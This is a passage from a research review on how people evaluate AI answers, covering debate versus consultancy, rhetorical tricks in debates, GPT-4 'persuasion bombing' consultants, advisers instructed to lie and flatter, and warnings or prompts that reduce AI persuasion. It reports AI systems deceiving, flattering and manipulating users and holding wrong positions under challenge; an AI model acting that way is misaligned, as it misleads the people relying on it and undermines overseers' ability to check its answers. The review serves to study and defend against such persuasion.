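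| Technique | g | l | Net gain at p = 75% | Net gain at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading both arguments, if there is no loss | 16 points | 0 | +4.0 points | +0.8 points |
| Reading both arguments, if there is a small loss | 25 points | 3 points | +4.0 points | −1.6 points |
| Trusting everything less | 20 points | 20 points | −10.0 points | −18.0 points |

Under both readings of Study 1, the technique works equally well when the model is 75% accurate, but at 95% it is slightly helpful under one reading and harmful under the other. Whether it is worth using with a better model therefore depends on a three-point loss that the study was too small to detect. Recchia and colleagues mention a similar experiment that did find such a loss, though with AI judges instead of people. Seeing both sides argued helped those judges when the overseen model was wrong and hurt them when it was right.

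In Study 2, people with the guidance moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as the others did, but moved less towards its right ones. The guidance therefore seems to have done some harm and no good, so using it would not be worthwhile at any value of p.

Discernment changes by g − l, so a gain of 25 points and a loss of 3 improve it by 22 points, even though an evaluator at p = 95% makes more mistakes overall.

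Counting mistakes assumes that they are all equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the technique reduces total harm when k(1 − p)g is greater than pl. In the same example at 95%, k only has to be above about 2.3. Approving a faulty dose of medicine is surely more than 2.3 times as bad as double-checking a correct one, so a hospital might adopt a technique that a team summarising meetings should reject.

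Organisations can also show both arguments only for the types of question where the system is less accurate. For example, a system that is right 95% of the time overall may be right on only 70% of questions about recent tax changes. Evaluators could then read both arguments for those questions and skip the arguments elsewhere. This requires a record of the system's accuracy by type of question.

Another choice is when to reveal which answer the AI prefers. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators who know the preference, or can guess it, may be biased before any technique begins. But hiding it altogether would discard useful evidence, because the preference of a system that is right 75% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3. An evaluator could read both arguments first, write down a probability and only then see the preference. Someone who gave answer B a 60% probability and then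 learned that the AI preferred A should move to 67% for A, provided that the arguments and the AI's preference don't rest on the same mistake.

### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

Debate extends this idea by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers and attack each other's claims before a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles the usual situation of someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

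The resemblance is imperfect because researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. That sets p at 50% in the formula above, so a technique helps whenever g exceeds l. Success against such a consultant is weak evidence that a technique would help with a system that chooses its own answers and gets 95% of them right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any such method had beaten a modern frontier model that chose its own side.

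In early results, the benefit of debate depended on whether humans or AI did the arguing. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could see. They were right 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% after consulting one human. With AI debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no advantage. The AI consultant was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

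We shouldn't assume that AI will remain bad at lying. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more skilled, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. This is a strong argument for debate if people respond as those judges did.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test, with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. In one, participants decided whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for research and given up on the idea. Participants chose an answer, read three short rounds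 of debate or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again, without looking anything up.

In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose significantly, from 41% to 58%. Among the 80 people who consulted a single advocate, accuracy did not improve (51% to 49%), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement from debate is probably smaller than it looks. The debate group started with unusually low accuracy, and its final accuracy was only nine percentage points above the consultancy group's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Two more groups read the same kind of debate before going on to a discussion. Combining the published figures for all three groups gives a firmer estimate. Accuracy among these 324 people rose from 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than guessing.

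The combined figures also show how debate changed people's minds.

| | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|
| After a debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| After a single advocate | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The single advocate changed minds from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Debate corrected people at about 2.2 times the rate at which it misled them, which shows real discernment but is below the ratio of 3 that the formula requires at p = 75%. If the same rates applied to evaluators who had begun by accepting an AI's answer, debate would help only when the AI was right less than about 69% of the time. The rates may well differ for such evaluators, because the participants' first answers were often little more than guesses, and people may abandon a guess more readily than a reliable system's answer.

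A final accuracy of 59% is also sobering because the false side was hard to defend. Carro and colleagues required the debater with the false statement to stay consistent with a broader falsehood, such as the claim that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Many readers still sided with that debater, even though an equally capable opponent could cite Concorde. A quick web search would have settled that question. When a claim is easy to look up, doing so is better than relying on a debate, which may be most useful for showing the evaluator which claim to check.

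Some other results are more encouraging. Participants who rated their confidence at 75 or higher after a debate were right more often, with 74% accuracy. The researchers also took majority votes among groups of three participants who had read the same debate. These votes were right 62.5% of the time, or 65% when confident members' votes counted for more. Live discussion between judges did not help, consistent with the earlier finding that averaging separate judgements is an easy way to improve them.

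Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would make debate cheaper, but the benefit was much less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

### Rhetoric in a debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can sway readers of a debate when the evidence stays the same. The debates were about detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: repeating an early claim to anchor the reader, adding logical fallacies, adding jargon or making the speeches longer. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and said which suspect was guilty,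 earning a small bonus if they were right.

The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four methods shifted verdicts in that direction, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any single method. The shift is close in size to the ten-point improvement from debate in the combined figures above, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

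The effect may be larger here than in an ordinary debate, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way. Also, only one side used the tricks. If both did, the effects might cancel out, and the evaluator would just have more to read. The greater risk comes from training, because a developer who rewards debaters for winning will reinforce whatever helps them win, and these results suggest that bad arguments in confident language do.

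Stronger models may make all this harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger. The studies by Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are more than three years old. Claude Opus 4.5 is far more capable than either, and developers have since released stronger models. A current model would probably answer many of those law and medicine questions correctly, which would raise p. It would also argue better for a wrong answer, which would probably lower g. Both changes weaken the case for routinely showing people arguments for both answers.

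### What a direct test of ACH would need

None of the experiments described so far had people apply ACH or a deception checklist to an AI's output. Showing both arguments comes closest. It shows the evaluator a rival hypothesis, as the columns of an ACH matrix do, but omits the row-by-row ratings and the scoring rule. It also omits the hypothesis that the AI is trying to win approval, which was the most useful addition in the payment software example.

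A direct test could randomly assign evaluators to read an AI's answer with no technique, a one-line prompt to consider the opposite, an ACH matrix or a deception checklist. The prompt is an important comparison because the trial with fifty analysts found no advantage for ACH over something similar. All evaluators should have the same amount of time, since a matrix might otherwise help only by slowing them down. Some wrong answers should be unintentional mistakes and others should come from a model instructed to mislead, because a checklist might work on only one kind.

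The trial would also have to be large. Study 1 implies that evaluators normally handle roughly 82% of right answers correctly. At that rate, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss requires about 950 judgements of right answers in each group. The same chance of detecting a two-point loss, which at p = 95% would cancel a 38-point gain on the wrong answers, requires about 5,900. More are needed if each person makes many judgements, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

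## Questioning the AI directly: consultants using GPT-4 and repeated advice

An evaluator who doubts an AI's answer is more likely to question the AI than to fill in a matrix, perhaps by asking where a figure came from or pointing out that two claims conflict. None of the studies of this habit tests a formal intelligence technique, but together they give a fairly good idea of when questioning works.

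### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Steven Randazzo and five colleagues studied management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) for a paper called *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

Accounts of the study give different numbers of participants. Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, gives 72, while *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244. The most likely explanation is that 244 people did the task and 72 of them tried to check GPT-4's answers. The average would then be 18 prompts per person, which is more plausible for one business case than the 60 per person if only 72 people took part. If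 this is right, 70% of the consultants never tried to check GPT-4's answers, which may matter more than how it responded to those who did.

*Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?*, a newsletter from the training company Skills4Good AI, counts 132 attempts by consultants to check facts, expose inconsistencies or disagree outright. Walsh describes three stages in GPT-4's replies. It first added statistics and other information to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and offered assurances that it was making an effort, but kept the recommendation. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of tactics. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that much of the data was unrequested and that its volume could overwhelm consultants. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

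They grouped the tactics under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- **Credibility:** GPT-4 displayed its calculations, apologised for an error while treating it as minor, or suggested that the user had failed to supply the data.
- **Logic:** It offered comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported its first conclusion.
- **Emotion:** It echoed the consultant's wording, praised the consultant's judgement and wrote "we", as though the two were partners.

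These categories also fit many honest replies. Under this scheme, a correct calculation counts as an appeal to credibility even when the consultant asked for it. Skills4Good AI reports that all 132 attempts led to escalation, but that is less surprising when the categories are this broad. It is also unclear how the count fits the three stages. If each attempt was a single challenge, the 72 people averaged fewer than two each, and at most 30 of them could have made three.

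### What a control group would have added

The study had no comparison group. It followed people who chose to challenge GPT-4, perhaps mainly when its answers were weak. GPT-4 might also have written just as much to someone who politely asked for more detail. Researchers could test this by repeatedly giving GPT-4 either a challenge or a neutral request, chosen at random, after the same answer and comparing the replies.

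To show that questioning GPT-4 does harm, researchers would need to compare consultants who question it with consultants who spend the same time with the company's data. Randazzo told Walsh that people may accept the output because they are "simply beaten down enough", but Walsh's article gives no figure for how often this happened. Harvard Business School describes an earlier trial with 758 BCG consultants, which four of the researchers had worked on. Consultants were randomly assigned to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Researchers can use that design to test whether GPT-4 helps consultants, but not whether questioning it helps them.

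Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, doubts that the business case had a correct answer, and remarks that a business student might also defend a recommendation when a professor challenges it. The objection is fair, because if two brands are both reasonable investments, it was reasonable for GPT-4 to stand by its choice. Walsh writes that GPT-4 also defended wrong suggestions, but a task with an undisputed answer would have settled the matter.

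Downes also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. Newer models may admit mistakes more readily, but they could also argue better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* and found that additional training could raise a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%.

### Five conversations with the same adviser

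Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with comparison groups and questions that had correct answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. One question asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. Participants got about half the questions right. They then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. They could not look anything up.

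The adviser was usually GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. The second column gives their average confidence in their own answer beforehand.

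| Experiment | Confidence | Adviser had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, participants were unsure about the fifth question, and about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third, the researchers picked the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched changed a right answer to a wrong one.

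Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce an adviser's influence. People resisted some of the individual falsehoods but did not conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Trust also began high instead of building over time, even though the instructions had warned everyone that the adviser might be wrong.

With feedback, people learned to distrust the bad adviser, but only partly. On two-option questions, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because people can choose the other answer. Yet in the first experiment, participants rated this adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and 61% still took its advice. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong so often, rating honest error and deliberate deception about equally as explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on the same scale). An evaluator who notices a run of mistakes may therefore not know whether to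 report a fault or suspect an attempt to mislead.

### What feedback did not teach

In the third experiment, feedback did not reduce the number of people misled overall. It made people less likely to believe the adviser who had always been wrong and more likely to believe the one who had always been right, even though both now argued for a wrong answer. Averaged over the two advisers, 44% of people switched to the wrong answer with feedback and 43% without it.

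Deferring to the good adviser was reasonable. When participants were at least 90% confident of an answer, they were still wrong 45% of the time. Someone who has seen an adviser get four out of four right might cautiously guess that it is right five times in six. Given both figures, Bayes' rule puts the adviser's chance of being right at 80% when it disagrees with a confident participant. These participants were unlucky that the adviser's first error came on a question they had answered correctly.

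A good record is therefore weak protection against an AI that is reliable until misleading someone matters. A double agent can gain trust the same way, by passing on true reports first. An organisation that collects feedback on its AI system should keep checking a sample of high-stakes answers, however good the record becomes.

Feedback is also scarcer outside the laboratory. People tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, and the outcome of financial or career advice may take years to appear. Even then, an investment may have failed for reasons unrelated to the advice. Organisations can create their own feedback by regularly giving the system questions with known answers and showing evaluators the results.

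### Talking to the adviser compared with reading its answer

In the third experiment, half the participants saw a one-line hint that stated the adviser's answer without reasons, instead of having a conversation. In the final round, hints changed 17% of answers and conversations changed 42%.

The earlier rounds gave more favourable results for conversation, though this finding makes it look dangerous. The table covers the first four rounds for people who received no feedback and had initially disagreed with the adviser.

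| | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 33 points |
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% | −7 points |

Compared with reading a hint, talking to the adviser made people 16 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers and 56 points more likely to accept correct ones. By these figures, conversation leads to more correct decisions whenever the adviser is right in more than 22% of disagreements. Most useful AI systems would easily pass that threshold, although the comparison is exploratory.

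The participants in these rounds were confident, and this benefit seems to require confidence. Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments and estimated that advisers with the right answer had an advantage of about 17 points when the other person was 90% confident, but only about 1 point when that person was 50% confident. People can test an adviser's claims against what they already know about a subject, but those who know little, who are also the most likely to ask, have nothing to test the claims against.

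In Jones and colleagues' experiments, conversations with more messages were no more persuasive than shorter ones, and in the second experiment they were slightly less so. Stubborn participants may have talked for longer, which would hide an effect of length. Such an effect is plausible because each question gives the AI another chance to respond, and Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage over expert humans to its ability to deliver a lot of information quickly. The hints offered neither reasons nor replies, so the difference between hints and conversations could come from the arguments alone. A third group that read a written argument and could not respond would separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the exchange.

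The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. People ended up with GPT-5's assigned answer in 83% of conversations and with the human adviser's in 65%, including conversations where they had agreed from the start. A perfect record made GPT-5 much more persuasive in the final conversation (90%, compared with 55% after a mixed record) but made little difference for human advisers (51% and 45%).

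Human advisers were also worse at defending falsehoods, succeeding 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one in the final conversation. When they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected, they succeeded only 26% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Questioning a person may work partly because many people are bad at lying, and evaluators who rely on their experience of questioning people will overestimate what they can learn by questioning an AI.

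### When the adviser backs down

Questioning can make an AI abandon a false position. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. AI advisers assigned to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations, because simple doubling rules out day 5. Nearly half of all the AI's concessions came on that question, and 11 of the 30 questions produced none.

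Across the four experiments, the AI backed down in 8% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer and in one of the 1,467 in which it defended a right one. A concession was therefore very strong evidence of an error. But because the AI usually held firm even when it was wrong, its persistence was very weak evidence that it was right. If an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an answer is wrong, hearing the AI defend it should lower that estimate only to about 19%.

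Concessions may be disappearing as a warning sign. GPT-5 did not back down in any of its 702 conversations. The researchers had removed some of the questions that caused the most concessions, including the sourdough one, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded on the remaining questions in 4.6% of the conversations in which it was wrong. GPT-5 may just be better at following an instruction to defend an answer.

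An AI without such an instruction might concede much more readily, as ChatGPT did when Hills asked whether it could be wrong. But a model that always conceded would be no easier to check than the one the consultants used, which would not back down.

### Tactics and traits linked to persuasion

Jones and colleagues had another model label the tactics in each conversation. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. If the adviser's first message contained flattery, the odds of persuading the participant were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. Misleading statements were also linked to success, although human coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Advisers who appealed to authority or acknowledged the participant's point were less likely to persuade. The tactics were not assigned at random, so advisers may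 have used some of them in response to participants who were already giving in or resisting.

Walsh's article recommends training employees to recognise an AI's persuasive tactics. This might help, but the tactics change between models. GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of comparable conversations and GPT-5 in 8%, but GPT-5 made more misleading statements when it was wrong (84% compared with 66%), and these are much harder to notice than flattery.

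Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, was the trait most clearly linked to resistance. A person one standard deviation above the average was about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability gave no detectable protection. People who rated themselves higher were more accurate at first, but the adviser changed their minds just as often. Many of them were students, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the finding is little evidence about senior specialists. It is still a reason not to assume that some background in a subject makes someone a safe evaluator.

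According to the labels, a false statement is a more useful sign of a wrong answer than any tactic. AI advisers made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations where they defended a wrong answer and in 7% where they defended a right one. Finding a false statement therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 13 in favour of the answer being wrong, which would raise the probability of an error from 20% to 77%. If a complete check found nothing false, the probability would fall from 20% to below 2%. Participants mostly failed to notice the false statements during the conversations, and they had no way to look them up.

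These advisers had permission to lie, so an AI that makes honest mistakes may show a different pattern. The 7% also includes wrong details in otherwise correct arguments. When GPT-5 defended the right answer to the billiard-ball question, it repeatedly gave the height of the scaled-down Mount Everest as about 0.15 mm instead of about 0.04 mm. An evaluator who finds a false claim should ask whether the conclusion depends on it.

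### Explanations written to persuade

Many AI systems show people a prediction and an explanation without any conversation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested whether the wording of the explanation matters. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. They saw facts such as the student's study time and absences, along with a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style, while others got no explanation. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned after each whether they had been right.

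The style of explanation had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the researchers had expected persuasive explanations to make people less accurate. It did affect how often people followed the AI. People who read neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, which could be due to chance. Extremely persuasive ones had even less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put readers off.

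Following a mostly correct AI more often did not improve accuracy, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. The explanations seem to have raised trust in the AI without helping people recognise its mistakes. People also took longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, as were 31% of those who read neutral explanations. The share was about 23% for either persuasive style, though the difference may be due to chance.

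Walsh's article advises users to ask for neutral, academic replies instead of confident stories. The experiment gives some reason for caution about this advice, because neutral explanations most clearly increased reliance. A calm tone may remove a warning sign without correcting the error. However, the experiment did not test deliberate deception, because each explanation supported the AI's real prediction. Participants also received feedback that most evaluators would not have.

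### Checks that bring in outside information

An evaluator who questions an AI gets more text from the same AI. That text can contain a contradiction or a useful fact, but the evaluator still needs evidence from another source to judge it. Intelligence services look for independent channels of information for the same reason.

| Check | Can the AI shape the result? |
|---|---|
| Ask the AI if it is sure | Yes |
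| Ask for its calculations or sources | Yes, until somebody repeats the calculation or opens the source |
| Ask again in a new conversation | Yes, although a different answer exposes a careless error |
| Recalculate a key figure from the original data | No, if the data did not come from the AI |
| Test the result in a way the AI could not prepare for | No |
| Compare the system's past answers with what happened | No, if someone else keeps the record |

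In the clothing case, a consultant who doubted GPT-4's recommendation could have recalculated one brand's growth from the company's figures. That takes a few minutes, and further argument from GPT-4 would not change the result. Walsh's article also recommends fact-checking outside the chat and using other AI systems to critique the output. A second model helps only if it does not miss the same errors as the first.

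Outside information can also undo persuasion afterwards. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who talked to the version promoting the conspiracy rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the misleading effect. This is encouraging, but someone first has to notice that a correction is needed, and the users' ratings would not have identified the misleading AI.

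Leaving the chat is not enough, since the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident even when those answers were wrong. Questioning may be most useful for deciding what to look up. An evaluator can ask the AI which facts would have to be different for the other answer to be right, choose the one easiest to verify, then close the chat and check it.

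## Warnings and forced pauses during conversations with persuasive AI

An evaluator will close the chat and check a fact only if something makes checking seem necessary. A short warning or an interruption might prompt that check, and either takes far less time than completing a matrix or appointing a critic. If these measures protect people equally well, organisations have little reason to teach formal techniques for this purpose.

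### Forewarning, inoculation and cognitive forcing

Forewarning means telling people in advance that someone may try to persuade them. People who recognise an attempt at persuasion tend to examine the arguments more critically and think of objections.

Inoculation adds practice in finding the flaws in an argument. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961, by analogy with vaccination, that people who meet a weakened form of an argument and work out what is wrong with it should resist the full-strength version better. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes how researchers later used the idea against online misinformation. They showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false choices, and viewers became better at spotting manipulative content. In a game called Bad News, players learn the tricks by writing misinformation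 themselves. Komissarov argues that students should likewise experience AI failures, such as invented citations, but says this use of inoculation has not been tested empirically.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation, but didn't help them tell true from false unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. However, a meta-analysis of 33 experiments found that inoculation did improve discernment.

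Cognitive forcing makes a person do something before continuing, such as writing down an answer before seeing the AI's. In one-off decisions, it has reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explanations have. But three versions of it failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. ACH is arguably a very demanding form of cognitive forcing, since analysts must fill in every cell before they reach a conclusion.

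### A warning of 57 words

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested forewarning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment, and one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5 in the second. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Before the conversation, some participants read a 57-word warning that AI answers are not always accurate or balanced, that people can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may emphasise one side of an issue.

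Without the warning, attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). A 48% cut to the average movement would be about four points, but when the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was only 2.1 points. Movement without the warning varied widely between topics, and the two calculations presumably give the topics different weights.

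Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the AI always pushed people with strong views toward milder answers. This drift should affect both groups equally, so the warning may have removed more than 48% of the real persuasion. On the other hand, people who have just read about manipulation may be reluctant to admit that an AI changed their minds.

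In the second experiment, another group received the general warning and was also told which side the AI would argue for. Both together reduced the shift by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. The difference was not significant (p = 0.86), but based on the published figures, the experiment could have missed an extra benefit of up to about three points. General trust in AI did not fall significantly. This is encouraging, but people who trust AI in general can still dismiss a correct argument in a particular conversation.

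A label that only identifies a chatbot as an AI seems not to make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that promoted a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label probably made little difference because at least 98% of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its persuasive aim, support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants reported more mental arguing against the chatbot, and they did not leave the conversation early. The notice depended on the campaign being honest about its instructions, which a manipulative operator would not be. Orchinik and Rand's general warning can be given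 without the operator's cooperation.

### What opinion questions cannot show

A warning could halve belief change either by helping people reject bad arguments or by making them ignore good and bad arguments alike. On a question with no correct answer, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, the results would look the same in both cases. One of Orchinik and Rand's questions, whether illegal immigration increases crime, is partly factual, but with 15 questions and three groups, only about 27 people per group would have discussed it.

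In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who disagreed with an AI adviser and talked to it accepted 81% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. A warning that halved both figures would reduce discernment (the gap between them) from 33 points to about 16. It would lead to more correct decisions only if the AI was right in fewer than 37% of disagreements, and most systems worth using are right more often than that.

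Some evidence suggests that a warning need not weaken truthful persuasion. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and an AI argued against it with evidence. Telling 132 of them beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not substantially reduce its effect on their beliefs, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers instructed the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning. They had planned groups large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they would probably have detected a reduction like the one in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

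These experiments do not show that any single warning both halves misleading persuasion and leaves truthful persuasion intact. The notice in the conspiracy experiment revealed the AI's goal, while Orchinik and Rand's warning also raised the possibility of bias. The topics and models differed too. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning to people talking to an AI that argues for a conspiracy theory and to people talking to one that argues against it.

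### Warnings that changed little

Two other large experiments found that warnings changed people's opinion of an AI more than how much it influenced them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it, but did not significantly change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The study could have missed a small benefit, but probably not one as large as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

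In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 keen readers to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot promoted those books, 61.2% of people chose one. With an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% still did, and the difference was not significant. The warning and labels raised people's average score for identifying the promoted books from 17.9% to 35.1%. Choosing a sponsored book was not necessarily a mistake, because the random sponsorship did not indicate a book's quality.

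Warnings may work best when people already hold an opinion they can keep. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI mostly argued against people's own opinions, so a warning gave them a reason not to change their minds. This wouldn't apply to someone choosing from a large catalogue, who has no initial opinion, or to someone whose chatbot agrees with them, who has no reason to resist. The explanation is uncertain, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their notice's effect depended on how much people initially supported the policy. If it is right, though, evaluators should write down their own answer before reading the AI's, so that they have an opinion to keep when warned.

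### Prompts during the conversation

AI Watchdog is a program that monitors a chat and interrupts when it detects manipulation. It appears on screen as an animated dog that barks, names the suspected tactic and shows a short prompt to reflect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 people, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with help from GPT-4o. At ten points, the researchers had GPT-4o use a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or describing one hotel much more warmly than another, and then offer a suggestion or a choice.

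The experiment compared advance briefings with prompts during the chat, each with and without a writing task.

| Group (30 people each) | Steered choices that followed the AI |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Prompt during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Prompt during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

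Only the dismissible prompt made a significant difference. Half the people with no intervention chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible prompt. Recognition of manipulation did not improve in any group. People could flag suspicious messages at any time, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the groups reported similar awareness of manipulation afterwards.

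It is too early to conclude that making people write is counterproductive. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that requiring a reply could have made the prompt anywhere from 1 point more effective to 20 points less effective. The program also accepted any reply, even a single word. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have distracted people from examining the AI's message. That is a concern for ACH, which requires far more writing, but its matrix also directs attention to the evidence, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

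Following the AI less often was not always an improvement. If GPT-4o praised someone's taste and then suggested a good museum, accepting the suggestion counted as giving in to manipulation. Participants also made choices after ordinary messages, which could show whether the prompts made them reject good suggestions too. However, the published rates cover only the choices that GPT-4o tried to steer.

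False alarms were common. In the group with dismissible prompts, each person saw an average of about 13 alerts, four of them on messages the researchers had not designed to be manipulative. The program caught 87% of the planned manipulation and flagged 23% of the other messages. This was tolerable when a third of the messages were manipulative. If only one message in 100 were, the same program would be right about once in every 27 alerts, and people would soon learn to dismiss them.

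### Fifteen minutes as a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, came closer to inoculation by having people play a language model during its training. Players predict the next word in a text, imitate model answers to questions, and then choose the answer that would earn a higher reward. They also produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotional appeals. The exercise takes about 15 minutes. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

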